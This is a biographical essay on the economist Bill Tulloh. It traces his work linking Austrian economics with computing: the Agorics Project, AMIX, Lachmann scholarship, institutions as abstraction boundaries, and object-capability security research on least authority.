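# Bill Tulloh: from Austrian economics at George Mason University to co-founding Agoric

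## Who is Bill Tulloh, and how did a student of economics come to work on computing?

Bill Tulloh is an economist whose work combines economics and computer science. As a graduate student at George Mason University in Virginia, Tulloh worked with the economist Don Lavoie and in 1989 helped found the Agorics Project, a group of economists and computer scientists. Tulloh later co-founded Agoric, a company that makes software for smart contracts, which are agreements whose terms a program carries out. Both names come from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. The company is separate from the university group, and both are separate from Agorics, an earlier company that Microsoft bought.

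Two short biographies, Liberty Fund's *Bill Tulloh* and the entry on Agoric's team page, list most of Tulloh's jobs without dates. The dates below come mostly from publications.

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Graduate student at George Mason; co-founder of the Agorics Project |
| 1990–1993 | Joint papers with Lavoie and Howard Baetjer on economics and programming |
| No dates given | Market manager at AMIX, an online market for information |
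| 1994 | Lavoie's edition of Ludwig Lachmann's essays appears, prepared with Tulloh's help |
| No dates given | Product manager and director of business development at software companies that the biographies do not name |
| No dates given | Lead researcher on the Virus Safe Computing project at George Mason |
| 2006 | Book chapter with the computer scientist Mark S. Miller |
| No dates given | Co-founder of, and economist at, Agoric |
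| 2018 and 2024 | An essay on Lachmann, then a short biography of him with the historian Hans Eicholz |

Neither biography mentions a degree. Lavoie called Tulloh a graduate student, and the author note at Econlib, an online economics library, describes Tulloh as Lavoie's research assistant. The contributor list in *Humane Economics* (2006), a memorial volume for Lavoie edited by Jack High, adds only that Tulloh was formerly with the university's School of Public Policy.

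### The economics of scattered knowledge

Tulloh studied Austrian economics at George Mason. Carl Menger began the Austrian school in Vienna in the 1870s, and Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig Lachmann carried it on. Austrian, or market process, economists study how people coordinate their plans when knowledge is scattered among them and their expectations differ.

Hayek posed the problem in a 1937 article, "Economics and Knowledge". Nobody knows everything relevant to how best to use a society's resources. A shopkeeper knows which goods are selling this week, and an engineer knows that a machine stands idle on Thursdays. Much of this knowledge goes stale quickly or is hard to put into words. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a mine floods and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on another continent use less of it without hearing about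 the flood.

Property rights matter here as much as prices. They define what each person can decide, so people can plan without first finding out what everybody else intends. They also give buyers and sellers something definite to exchange, and without exchange there are no market prices.

Mises had already used this kind of reasoning against socialism. In 1920 he argued that if the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no market prices, and planners could not tell which way of making something was cheaper. Market socialists answered that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. By the 1960s one of them, the Polish economist Oskar Lange, had suggested that an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations. In the standard history of this "socialist calculation debate", the market socialists had answered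 the Austrians, or the Austrians had at least retreated to a weaker claim.

Lavoie's first book, *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), disputed that history. Lavoie argued that firms find out what a thing costs to make, and whether anyone wants it, largely by competing with one another. A big enough computer could process any data that already existed, but without that rivalry, much of the data would never exist.

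Lavoie was well placed to make an argument about computers. He took a bachelor's degree in computer science at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in 1973 and a doctorate in economics at New York University in 1981, and he taught at George Mason from 1981 until his death in 2001. The earliest item in the list of his writings that Tulloh compiled for *Humane Economics* is a paper on simulating musical composition. He was interested in artificial intelligence and economic planning, which both raise the question of how much of what people know can be written down and given to a machine.

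### The Agorics Project

In a prefatory note in the journal *Market Process* in 1990, Lavoie described how the group began. Tulloh had written a paper for one of Jack High's courses, and the economists had discovered a set of papers in which Miller and K. Eric Drexler proposed organising computer systems as markets. Drexler ran the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson at the time. In August 1989 there was a visit to AMIX and Xanadu, two companies in Palo Alto, California. Xanadu, where Miller was one of the architects, was building a system for publishing and linking documents. That September the economists began to meet with graduate students from George Mason's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

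Miller and Drexler wanted to use economics to improve computing. The George Mason group took its name and much of its starting material from their "agoric papers", but it set out mainly to see what economists could get from computer science.

The central one is *Markets and Computation*, which Miller and Drexler published in 1988. It recounts that the first programs were small enough for one person to plan. As programs grew, one part would change data that another part relied on, which caused errors. Programmers responded by dividing programs into objects, units that keep their own data private and act only on requests from other units. An object can be tiny or as large as a whole database. Its programmer can rely on other code not changing its data, much as a landowner can rely on neighbors not moving the fence. Miller and Drexler concluded that computer science had "reinvented the notion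 of property rights".

It had done so only for data. The operating system still allocated memory and processor time by general rules, which could not account for which task mattered most at a given moment. Miller and Drexler proposed to extend ownership to these resources. They defined an agoric system as a software system that uses market mechanisms and is built on foundations that let objects hold information, access and resources privately and transfer them by mutual consent.

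In the version they sketch, storage and processor time have owners, who charge other objects for using them. An object passes these costs on to whichever object it serves, and may add a royalty for its author. The user ultimately pays for everything the request has used. Each object needs only one rule, which is to sell its product for more than its inputs cost. If an object must pay three units for processor time and two for storage to produce an answer, and the best offer for the answer is six, it should do the work. If a more urgent job bids the processor time up to five, the same work costs seven, so the object should leave the processor to the other job, and neither object needs information about what the other is doing.

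Miller and Drexler acknowledged that accounting and negotiation take computing time themselves, and that for very small transactions they would use more than they saved. Here they drew on Ronald Coase, who had asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate so well, and had answered that using the market has costs. They expected small objects to be grouped likewise into "firms" that run on simple internal rules, with competition determining how large these should be. Where one person owns the machine and all the software, the currency only circulates internally, and the only possible gain is the information in the prices.

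Whether a simple program can trade sensibly at all is a harder question. Human markets have intelligent participants, and Miller and Drexler accepted that analogy alone could not make the case for agoric systems. They pointed to laboratory auctions in which people traded abstract tokens using only bids and acceptances, which gave some idea of how little a trader needs. They also admitted that nobody had yet built an agoric system, and devoted a section to explaining why the idea could still be good. Programs that trade are now a much closer prospect, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among AI agents.

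### "High-Tech Hayekians"

"High-Tech Hayekians: Some Possible Research Topics in the Economics of Computation" set out the group's own agenda in the same 1990 issue of *Market Process* as Lavoie's note. Lavoie wrote it with Tulloh and Howard Baetjer, another of his students. He credited Tulloh with finding most of the literature behind it and writing nearly all of its bibliographic appendix. There is no record of how they divided the rest of the work, so credit for the article's arguments belongs to all three.

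One topic was the agoric idea, in which objects hold property rights and bid for memory and processor time. In the article's example, Alpha has data, Beta has an algorithm and Gamma has a computer, and none of them can get a result alone. In a system like Miller and Drexler's, Gamma could rent out processor time and Beta could charge each time the algorithm ran, while barriers around each object kept Alpha's data from Beta and Beta's method from Alpha. This would make possible a trade that people otherwise avoid, since whoever hands over a copy of data or a program usually loses control of it. However, whoever controls the hardware can ordinarily look into the programs running on it, so Alpha and Beta must either trust Gamma or find a technical way to avoid relying on that trust.

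The authors also discussed neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. They related these to the idea of the mind as a spontaneous order, a pattern that arises from many parts responding to their own surroundings, with none of them in charge. Hayek had proposed a theory of this kind in *The Sensory Order* (1952), in which the connections between nerve cells sort incoming signals into the qualities people perceive. A neural network resembles Hayek's account because what it has learned is spread across its connections. It is less like a market, because its units lack the purposes and property that traders have.

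Another proposal was to simulate how money emerges. Menger had argued that money could arise without a ruler inventing it. In a barter economy, a baker who wants shoes may not find a shoemaker who wants bread. The baker does better to accept something that more people want, such as salt, and trade that for shoes. Each person who does this makes salt easier to trade, until nearly everyone accepts it as payment. One can test this argument by giving a population of programs different goods and wants, letting them learn from their trades, and seeing whether one good becomes the common means of payment.

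Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh had doubts about simulation themselves, and Austrian economics gives particular reasons for doubt. The programmer decides in advance what the simulated traders can want and notice, but in Lavoie's account, markets depend largely on people noticing things nobody had listed beforehand. If money emerges in the program, the programmed rules are sufficient to produce it, but real traders may have followed different rules. Lavoie kept thinking about the problem and in 1994 published a chapter cautiously titled "Austrian Models? Possibilities of Evolutionary Computation".

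The list of Lavoie's writings in *Humane Economics* gives a fair idea of what the project produced. In 1991 he, Baetjer and Tulloh published an article in a newsletter on object-oriented technology, relating the problems of large programs to the economists' critique of central planning, and a paper for a workshop on reusing software. A third paper, submitted to a programming conference in Bratislava, remained unpublished. The three and the economist Richard Langlois wrote *Component Software* (1993), a report for a technology consultancy on the coming market in ready-made program parts. Lavoie based an unpublished work from about 1995 on a paper he and Tulloh wrote about knowledge inside organisations. The group was founded to bring computer science to economists, but most of these works were for people who make software, so within a year or two its members were mainly bringing economics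 to programmers. The date the group stopped meeting is not documented.

### Selling information at AMIX

Tulloh worked at AMIX, the American Information Exchange, a company that tried to put Hayek's ideas about dispersed knowledge into practice. The economist Phil Salin founded it to let people sell what they knew to whoever needed it. Autodesk, the maker of design software, invested in June 1988, but a little over a year later John Walker (1989) had to write a memo, *Understanding AMIX*, to remind Autodesk's managers why it had invested.

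Whitaker and Salvio (1992), in *AMIX Introduction*, passed on AMIX's own account of its service to several mailing lists before most people had heard of the World Wide Web. Customers dialled in by modem. Anyone could offer a report, a piece of code or a set of fonts for between $1 and $500, and AMIX appointed no official experts. People could also post a question and hire someone to answer it for up to $2,000, which AMIX called miniconsulting. The two sides used structured electronic mail to make requests, negotiate and deliver the work. They chose whether payment fell due on agreement, delivery, acceptance or evaluation, and the system kept the records and transferred the money. AMIX offered to resolve any disputes. Both biographies of Tulloh describe the company as a smart-contract pioneer because software carried out part of the agreement, though people still judged the work and settled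 disputes.

Sellers paid for this on a sliding scale: 40% of the first $50, 25% of the next $50, 15% of the next $400 and 10% of anything above that. A $10 document cost its seller $4 in fees, and a $500 document cost $92.50, or 18.5%. The fees on low-priced documents were steep for a company that hoped to make small, cheap pieces of knowledge worth selling. Buyers paid a $50 set-up fee, plus charges for connection time and data.

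In January 1992, AMIX was setting up mostly technical markets, for computer products and software components, including code in the object-oriented languages Smalltalk and C++. *Component Software* discussed this kind of trade the following year. AMIX was also setting up a market for politics and economics. No source identifies which of these markets Tulloh managed or describes a market manager's daily work.

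Tulloh was most likely at AMIX around 1992, when there were markets to manage, though this is an inference from the company's history. In January 1992 AMIX was still recruiting sellers and planned to open in early summer. On 20 August, according to the press releases in Autodesk's *Farewell, Xanadu* (1992), Autodesk announced that it was giving up both AMIX and Xanadu to concentrate on its main business. AMIX had only recently opened to the public, and it cut its staff soon afterwards. Walker tried to finance a relaunch on the internet in 1993 but broke off the talks over a Californian tax dispute, as he relates on his website, Fourmilab. Chip Morningstar, who led AMIX's software development, and Dean Tribble, who helped to design its negotiation process and contract, are both listed on Agoric's team page.

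### Lachmann's essays

Tulloh was also helping Lavoie with a book unrelated to computers. Lavoie edited and introduced *Expectations and the Meaning of Institutions* (1994), a collection of essays by Lachmann, his former teacher. In *Demystifying Lachmann* (2018), an essay for an online symposium, Tulloh says he was given the task of compiling the articles, while Liberty Fund says he assisted Lavoie in preparing them. Both accounts are consistent with Tulloh doing much of the gathering as a research assistant and Lavoie having the final say as editor.

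Lachmann was born in Berlin, left for England when Hitler took power in 1933, and studied under Hayek at the London School of Economics. From 1975 to 1987 he was a visiting professor at New York University, where he trained younger Austrian economists and argued with older ones. As Eicholz and Tulloh explain in their biography of him for Econlib, Lachmann rejected most economists' assumption that markets generally tend towards equilibrium, a state in which everybody's plans fit together. People interpret the same situation differently, so they expect different things, and events are bound to upset some of their plans. When that happens to a business, its owners must regroup their capital, putting machines and buildings to uses they hadn't planned when they bought them.

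Tulloh recalls that in the late 1980s Lachmann had a reputation as the "dangerous" member of the trio who had revived Austrian economics, alongside Murray Rothbard and Israel Kirzner. Compiling the articles made Tulloh doubt that view. The early work in particular showed him that Lachmann shared the concerns of a broad continental tradition that included Menger, Max Weber, Mises and Hayek. Tulloh came to think that Lachmann's odd reputation owed more to the circumstances of the American revival than to anything odd in his ideas.

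Tulloh has continued to study the subject ever since. The economist Peter Lewin, who led the 2018 symposium in Liberty Matters, mentioned that Tulloh and Eicholz were researching Lachmann's little-known German period. In *Ludwig Lachmann and the Austrians* (2019), Lewin wrote that he owed a great deal to discussions with Tulloh. When the biography came out, its editor, David Henderson, wrote at Econlib (2024) that its two authors knew a lot more about Lachmann than he did.

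Lewin and Tulloh disagree about what mattered most to Lachmann. Lewin thinks it was expectations. Tulloh gives expectations a supporting role and thinks Lachmann's main question was the one Hayek asked in 1937, how the separate plans of people with partial knowledge can ever fit together. This matters because if Lachmann had cared only about diverging expectations, he would have left unexplained why markets work at all. On Tulloh's reading, Lachmann explained this through institutions.

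## What did Tulloh and Mark Miller argue that economists can learn from programmers?

Tulloh and Miller thought programmers had found an answer to a question Lachmann had only partly answered: how can institutions be steady enough to rely on and still adapt? People plan around institutions such as banks, railways and the post office. They can do this only if the institutions stay much the same, but an institution that never changed would soon stop being useful.

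Tulloh and Miller argued in *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (2006), their chapter in the memorial volume for Lavoie, that Austrian economists had studied prices and abstract rules but largely neglected the shop fronts, standardised contracts and particular markets that people deal with every day. They then applied the idea to Lachmann's theory in detail in *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order*. The manuscript is undated but cites work from 2016. Google's list of Miller's publications, *Mark S. Miller*, puts it under 2017 and describes it as due to appear in a volume on Lachmann's legacy.

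### Lachmann's question

Lachmann's interest in institutions grew partly out of a disagreement with his friend George Shackle, an economist who stressed how little anyone can know about the future. In 1959 Lachmann objected that Shackle's theory cut each moment of decision off from earlier ones. If so, people could never compare what they expected with what happened, and so could never learn from experience. Shackle replied that this was unfair, but Tulloh and Miller think Lachmann spent the next decade looking for what connects one moment of decision to the next.

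He had hinted at the answer in his 1950 inaugural lecture in Johannesburg. Someone who posts a letter assumes that the people who ran the postal service yesterday will want to run it today. This is a different kind of assumption from expecting the moon to rise, because postal workers can go on strike.

In *The Legacy of Max Weber* (1970), Lachmann described institutions as points of orientation. The sender of a letter doesn't have to predict what each postal worker will do, because they all plan around the same institution. Lachmann called the rules of property and contract fundamental institutions and thought they rarely changed. Secondary institutions, such as the post office, change often and grow gradually out of what people do in markets and elsewhere.

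Lachmann named four devices that reconcile stability with change:

- People have wide freedom to make contracts, so they can alter secondary institutions often.
- The fundamental institutions stay fixed, which makes all this alteration possible.
- People can widen an existing institution to serve new interests without upsetting the plans of those who already use it.
- There is a ban on changes that threaten to upset the social order.

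Tulloh and Miller wanted to explain what allows one part of an institution to change while people keep relying on the rest. They found many good clues but no unified theory.

### How programmers fit plans together

A program is a plan for a computer to carry out. Its programmer must make assumptions about how other programs will behave, much as a shopkeeper makes assumptions about suppliers and customers. If two programs rest on conflicting assumptions, running them together causes bugs, and the damage can spread to other programs. Tulloh and Miller compared these bugs to the way people's plans fail in an economy. They described four steps that programmers take to avoid such bugs, and gave an economic counterpart for each.

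Programmers begin by dividing a large task into smaller ones, which they call decomposition. Software for an online furniture shop might have one part that takes orders, another that tracks stock and another that handles payments. The counterpart in an economy is the division of labour and capital among people and firms.

Dividing a program's work among its parts doesn't settle which part may use what. If the parts that handle orders and stock can both change the record of how many chairs are in the warehouse, one may overwrite the other's changes. Programmers prevent this through encapsulation, which gives only one object direct access to the record. The economic counterpart is property, a comparison Miller also drew in his earlier work with Drexler.

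The private parts of a program still need a way to interact, which programmers provide through abstraction. They write an interface that specifies what other programs can request and what they will get. A good interface is an abstraction boundary, which hides why the client wants the service and how the provider delivers it. One program might request a sorted list to print a telephone directory, and another to find the highest exam mark. The sorting program can use any of a dozen methods, and its programmer can switch methods without telling anybody. Tulloh and Miller see secondary institutions as the economic counterpart of abstraction boundaries.

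Programmers call it "reuse" when one provider serves many clients with different purposes, and "polymorphism" when several providers deliver the same service in different ways. An interface written around one client's needs hinders reuse, while one that reveals the provider's methods hinders polymorphism because clients start to depend on those methods. Lachmann had come close to the idea of reuse in his theory of capital, where he pointed out that a machine or building can usually serve several purposes, though not an unlimited number. Tulloh and Miller added that different means can serve the same purpose.

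Composition is the step of joining the parts into a working whole. Its counterpart is the coordination of people's plans, which Tulloh and Miller call "never perfect, but always adaptive".

Economists already knew part of this from Herbert Simon's story about two watchmakers. Hora builds small assemblies that hold together by themselves, so when he is interrupted, he loses only the one he is working on. Tempus builds each watch piece by piece and has to start again after every interruption. Simon concluded that complex systems withstand disturbance better when they consist of stable modules, whose parts interact a lot with one another and little with anything outside the module.

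Tulloh and Miller accepted this but thought it left out half of a programmer's job. Simon mainly explained how to take a complex system apart, while programmers also have to put systems together and change them later. Early programmers who only divided tasks into subtasks ended up with modules that were hard to combine or adapt, because each served only the client it was written for. Similarly, one of Hora's assemblies might be stable but not fit any other watch.

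### Posting a letter

Tulloh's clearest example comes from *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions*, a July 2018 Liberty Matters post under his name alone. Claire wants to send her mother a birthday card, and Paul specialises in delivering birthday cards from Claire to Claire's mother. If they meet, their plans fit together. But if Claire wants to send a card to her sister, Paul can't help. The post office replaces this arrangement with a sender, an envelope and an address, and will carry a letter from anyone to anywhere.

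Claire's reason for using the post, the "why", is a birthday, and the next customer's may be an unpaid bill. The carrier's way of moving the mail, the "how", might be a train this year and a lorry next year. Both can vary because the service, the "what", is still to carry an addressed envelope. Lachmann had noticed that customers need to know collection and delivery times and almost nothing else about how the post office works.

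Economists usually worry about hidden information. For example, the seller of a used car may know about a fault that the buyer can't see. Programmers, following a 1972 paper by David Parnas, hide information on purpose. If a client's programmer doesn't know how a service works inside, the client can't depend on details that may change.

Suppose a second carrier opens in Claire's town that takes the same addressed envelopes but delivers them by bicycle. Claire can switch to it without learning anything new, and the carrier doesn't have to ask what she is sending or why. This is an example of polymorphism, because the two providers share the same interface.

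If one of the carriers offers tracking, customers who want it can follow their letters, and everybody else posts letters as before. Programmers call this subtyping. A subtype adds new behaviour but still meets every obligation of the original type, so it can replace the original without disrupting existing clients. Tulloh and Miller identified subtyping with Lachmann's device of widening an institution. If the carrier instead demanded the recipient's telephone number for every letter, customers with only an address could no longer use the service, and the new version would not be a subtype of the old one.

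However, an interface includes more than the format of an envelope. If the second carrier takes three weeks, Claire's card will miss the birthday even though she addressed it correctly. Customers also plan around speed, price and reliability, and they may not realise how much they depend on one of these until it changes. People can rely on such expectations without anyone writing them down, so an institution's boundary is harder to identify than a program's.

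### Bringing Lachmann and Hayek together

Tulloh and Miller also used abstraction boundaries to connect Lachmann's theory with Hayek's. In 1937 Hayek had written of fully compatible plans, which would require perfect foresight. By 1973, in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he was looking for as much compatibility as possible among people who can't foresee the future. He argued that in such a world only a system of abstract relationships can stay constant, while the particular people and things within it change.

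Tulloh and Miller regard these abstract relationships as abstraction boundaries. Hayek had explained how general rules give each person a protected domain, which corresponds to encapsulation. Lachmann had paid more attention to the places where people in separate domains interact. Together, the two accounts cover both protecting people's plans from interference and coordinating them.

Hayek's and Lachmann's views did diverge from the 1950s, as Lachmann came to suspect that Hayek's work on complex systems left no room for people's active interpretation of the world. Tulloh and Miller also acknowledged that Lachmann lacked Hayek's idea of emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts do not have on their own.

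Lewin doubted that Lachmann and Hayek were as close as Tulloh believed. In Liberty Matters' *Tulloh on Expectations and Institutions* (2018), he pointed out that neither of the essays on institutions in Lachmann's book on Weber mentions Hayek. He had also heard from two sources that Lachmann did not much like Hayek's later work on the subject. Tulloh answered that in his letters Lachmann was very excited about Hayek's work of the 1950s and 1960s and explained the Weber project to him. He added that Lachmann had published an essay in 1979 and a review in 1980 about *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. This is good evidence that Lachmann followed Hayek's later work closely, but it doesn't explain why he didn't mention Hayek in the Weber essays.

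### Testing the analogy

In *Ludwig Lachmann* (2018), which collects the text of the exchange, Lewin called the work on abstraction "tantalizing" but asked for a clearer explanation for people outside computing. He also questioned Tulloh's claim that secondary institutions are more than "rules of the game". They seemed to him to spell out how the general rules apply in particular settings.

In his reply, the post with the birthday card, Tulloh distinguished an abstraction layer from an abstraction boundary. A programming language creates a layer by hiding the details of the physical machine, so programmers can reason about their programs by logic alone. Property and contract law similarly let the people who live under them reason about what others may do without knowing each person's circumstances. A boundary lies between two parties on the same layer, such as Claire and the post office,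 and connects one party's ends with means that the other controls.

Tulloh conceded that one could speak of the rules of "the game of posting a letter", but thought this obscured how the interface coordinates plans. The disagreement is partly about words, since a carrier's terms of service are rules, as Lewin supposed. Tulloh was concerned with what such rules allow two strangers to do for each other.

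The economist Mario Rizzo worried about stretching the word "institution" too far. If Mary orders beef, pork and lamb from the butcher every week, that hardly makes her an institution. Tulloh responded that the distinction between general rules and interfaces matters whatever people call them.

In the same post, Tulloh described a trade-off. To coordinate, people need to know something about what others will do, but a plan that relies on too much detail will work in fewer circumstances. If Claire counts on a particular van leaving at ten past four, a new timetable can ruin her plan, but if she counts only on delivery within two days, the carrier can change its vans and timetables.

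Knowing little can also be dangerous. Rizzo gave the example of a new financial product that people believe carries little risk, until a rare loss damages the whole financial system. He used it to argue that even the best institutions probably can't prevent every breakdown. The example also raises a problem for information hiding, since people who trust a simple description of a product have little reason to examine the details it leaves out.

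Another difficulty is the comparison between a program and a human plan. David Prychitko, an economist from Lavoie's circle, criticised Lachmann's use of "the plan" as a category in a 1994 article. Tulloh and Miller admitted in a footnote that the concept leaves many questions open, but said Lachmann seemed aware of many of them. The objection deserves more than a footnote, because the analogy depends on the concept. A programmer writes a program's instructions before it runs, but people often start with a vague aim and work out what they want as they go. They may not have definite assumptions for an interface to reconcile.

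### Who redraws the boundaries?

An economy has no programmer who can decide to change an interface. In their 2006 chapter, Tulloh and Miller argued that drawing and redrawing abstraction boundaries is a neglected part of the market process, and in 2018 Tulloh attributed this work to entrepreneurs and their customers. This might happen with a standardised wheat contract, which fixes the grade, quantity and delivery date so that farmer and miller can trade without knowing each other's business. If millers begin to care about protein content, a merchant can offer a contract that specifies it, and if enough people prefer the new contract, it becomes the standard.

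The post office fits this account less well. In both Britain and South Africa, where Lachmann spent most of his career, it was a state monopoly for most of his life, and officials set the terms for ordinary letters. An interface can therefore be useful to everyone without having come from competition. Whoever controls it may also change it for their own benefit, and customers with no alternative will have to accept the change. *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order* says little about this power. It also gives no programming counterpart for Lachmann's fourth device, the ban on dangerous changes, and so leaves open who should decide which changes are dangerous.

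Lachmann did not draw a sharp line between designed and undesigned institutions. On Lewin's reading, he thought every designed institution picks up undesigned elements as the world changes. Gauderie's *Praxeological Institutionalism* (2026), which builds on Lachmann's theory, treats the two kinds as complementary but warns that design can undermine undesigned institutions. Tulloh thought that blockchains, shared digital ledgers that no single party controls, made new kinds of decentralised organisations and social institutions possible. In his opening essay for Liberty Matters, he wrote that blockchains had set off rapid experiments in secondary institutions and raised doubts about whether the results would hold together over time.

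The theory most needs examples like these. *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order* argues by analogy and doesn't follow any actual institution through a change. Lewin found the birthday card very helpful and asked for many more examples. But he expected Lachmann's theory of institutions to attract little further attention, because Austrian economists mostly turn to Hayek on the subject. Eight years later, Gauderie still described this approach as an uncommon topic in the Austrian literature.

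Tulloh has kept working on institutions, most recently with the economists Jason Potts and Kurt Dopfer in *Explaining institutional technology* (2025), which cites the 2006 chapter. Others have also applied computer scientists' ideas about composition to institutions. Tan (2022) used them in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Institutions under composition*, to design contracts, courts and digital platforms, and tried out some of the results in practice.

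## Why did an economist write about computer security?

Tulloh and Miller had used information hiding to explain institutions. With the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, they used it to explain why computers are so easy to attack and what might make them safer. This is linked to economics because deciding how much power a program should have requires knowing what the program is for, and that knowledge is scattered among the people and programs that use it.

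Tulloh did this work at George Mason University as a lead researcher on the Virus Safe Computing project. Agoric gives no dates for the project, but its likely funding suggests when it ran. In a footnote to *The Structure of Authority* (2005), written with Miller and Shapiro, Tulloh thanks the university's Critical Infrastructure Protection Project for financial support. George Mason and James Madison universities formed that project in May 2002, according to Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2003), and by July 2003 it had more than 30 research projects under way. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported in *Virginia Universities Team Up on Nation's Cyber Security* that a federal grant of $6.5 million paid for it. Tulloh's share is not documented. *The Structure of Authority* comes from a conference in Belgium in October 2004, so the support probably began between mid-2002 and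 that date.

Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, where Miller worked, had a group called the Virus Safe Computing Initiative. By 2006 the group was testing its software at George Mason's School of Public Policy, Tulloh's former department. The two efforts were probably connected, but no source explains how.

### A card game with too much power

The card game Solitaire needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and save the score in a file. On the Windows, Unix and Macintosh systems of 2005, it ran with all the authority of the person who launched it. It could delete any of that person's files, search their email or install a back door for sending spam. Solitaire's programmers probably had no such plans, but an attacker who found a serious bug in the game could use it to do all of these things.

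Miller and colleagues wanted programs to follow the principle of least authority, which is that a person or program should have only the power it needs for its current task. Authority includes indirect power, so a program without permission to open a file still has authority over it if it can get another program to change the file.

Users had few ways to limit a program's authority. They could run Solitaire as an ordinary application, with all their authority, or as an applet, with almost none. A Solitaire applet couldn't offer to save the score in a file the player chose. A sandbox was a compromise, usually a list of permitted actions that somebody set before the program started.

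Whoever writes a fixed list can't know what the user will ask for. A word processor may need any document on the machine at some point this year, but only one of them this afternoon. A list long enough for the year gives the program far too much authority today. Some sandboxes let a program request more authority as it runs, but then the user has to keep answering security questions.

### Two ways to copy a file

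The Unix commands `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` both copy the contents of the first file into the second.

When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell (the program that reads what the user types) passes the two file names to `cp` as text, and `cp` must find and open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any names, `cp` needs the authority to open every file the user can open. When the user copies a file with `cat`, the shell opens the two files and gives `cat` direct access to them, so `cat` needs only the authority to read one and write to the other.

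In practice Unix gave both programs all the user's authority, so `cat` was no safer than `cp`. But a system could remove the excess authority from `cat` without breaking it, while removing the same authority from `cp` would stop it from working. The minimum authority a program needs therefore depends on a design choice that few people would consider a security matter.

The object-capability model applies the `cat` approach to whole programs. Holding a reference to an object is both the means and the right to use it, and there is no other way to reach it. An object B can get a reference to an object C in only four ways:

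- An object that has references to both B and C passes B the reference to C.
- B creates C.
- An object that already has a reference to C creates B and gives it that reference.
- B had the reference when the system started.

If two groups of objects have no references connecting them, neither can affect the other. If a single object connects them, that object's code controls what passes between them. The model therefore has to exclude shortcuts such as global variables, which any part of a program can read or change.

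Good programmers already avoided global variables and needless connections to keep their code manageable. Parnas's information hiding limits the information available to each part of a program, and least authority extends this to limit what each part can do. Several people who had learned to program with least authority noticed that they kept doing so even when security didn't matter. Miller and colleagues therefore argued that programmers could not design a system first and leave its security to somebody else afterwards.

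### Hayek's argument applied to programs

Suppose a company asks one administrator to give every program, and every part of every program, the least authority it needs. The administrator would have to understand what each part is supposed to do, and that would change with every request. Miller and colleagues argued that nobody could know all this, just as Hayek had argued that nobody could know enough to coordinate everyone's plans in an economy.

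The knowledge of what authority a request needs exists locally. A user who opens a spreadsheet knows which spreadsheet it is, and an object that calls another to sort a list already has a reference to the list. If each request carries the authority needed to fulfil it, nobody has to decide centrally how much to grant.

There is no record of which author wrote this part. It cites Tulloh and Miller's chapter on abstraction boundaries, but Miller had been applying economics to computing since the 1980s, so the use of Hayek may not have come from Tulloh.

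The comparison is incomplete because local knowledge may not be enough either. In Hayek's economy, people learn something from prices about conditions they can't see, but users learn nothing from a request about the program that receives it. Someone who opens a customer list in a new application knows why they want to open it, but not whether the application will copy the list to a stranger. Least authority limits the damage the application can do, but the user still has to decide whether to trust it with the list.

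### Limits within limits

Miller and colleagues followed the principle through four levels of an imaginary office where Alan, Barb and Doug work.

The top level consists of people, each with an account. Barb lets Alan use some of her files because they work together. An attacker who tricks Alan into revealing his password gets only what Alan could use.

When Barb opens a spreadsheet called killer.xls in Excel, her computer gives Excel all her authority, though she wrote neither Excel nor the spreadsheet. A malicious macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, could delete her files and send itself to her friends. Doug's desktop gives Excel access to that one spreadsheet and little else.

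An application consists of modules, often written by different programmers. An email program's encryption module doesn't need the address book, so it shouldn't have access to it. At the lowest level, each object within a module can use only the objects it has references to.

Miller and colleagues claimed that the limits at these levels multiply. They were concerned with the "attack surface", which depends on how likely an attacker is to take control of part of a system and how much damage the attacker could then do. In an invented example of such damage, an attacker who breaks into an office with no internal limits can reach 10,000 files.

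| Limits on | Share of files still exposed | Files the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1/4 | 2,500 |
| Applications | 1/10 | 250 |
| Modules | 1/5 | 50 |
| Objects | 1/2 | 25 |

Together the limits leave one file in 400 exposed. Even the strictest limit alone would leave 1,000 files exposed.

The calculation assumes that each level removes the same share of the files, whatever the others have removed. Real limits may overlap. If the attacker takes over a module that needs all 250 of the application's files, the limits on modules remove none, and the attacker reaches 125 files instead of 25. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet know how to quantify the effect.

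### CapDesk and Polaris

They had two working prototypes. CapDesk was a desktop that ran applications written specially for it. It was written in E, a programming language designed mainly by Miller. One of these applications was a web browser that could display pages using a plug-in that might be malicious. Outside specialists reviewed the browser's security, but Miller and colleagues called it a proof of concept and not yet a practical browser.

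Polaris brought some of the same protection to ordinary Windows XP programs by running each one in a separate Windows account with very little authority. When the user double-clicked on a file, Polaris put a copy where that account could use it and kept the two in sync. Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006) reported in *Polaris* that this protected users so well that they no longer needed security dialogue boxes. Miller co-wrote the paper, but Tulloh did not.

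From June 2005, about 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and a few outside it tried an early version of Polaris. Viruses ran on several of their machines without doing harm, and one executive used Polaris for days without noticing it. These results are encouraging, but the developers ran the trial themselves and reported no comparison group. Many games would not run under Polaris, and it did not restrict network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a competitor. The security specialist Adam Shostack, in *Cool Tech At RSA*, thought it looked "like a winner" but pointed readers to a discussion of attacks on the way it isolated programs.

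Polaris also shows the limits that Miller and colleagues saw in legacy code, the older software that people can't easily replace. It could restrict what Excel had access to, but every part of Excel shared that access, so even the function that calculates square roots could overwrite the spreadsheet. An organisation could still become gradually safer by replacing old components one at a time.

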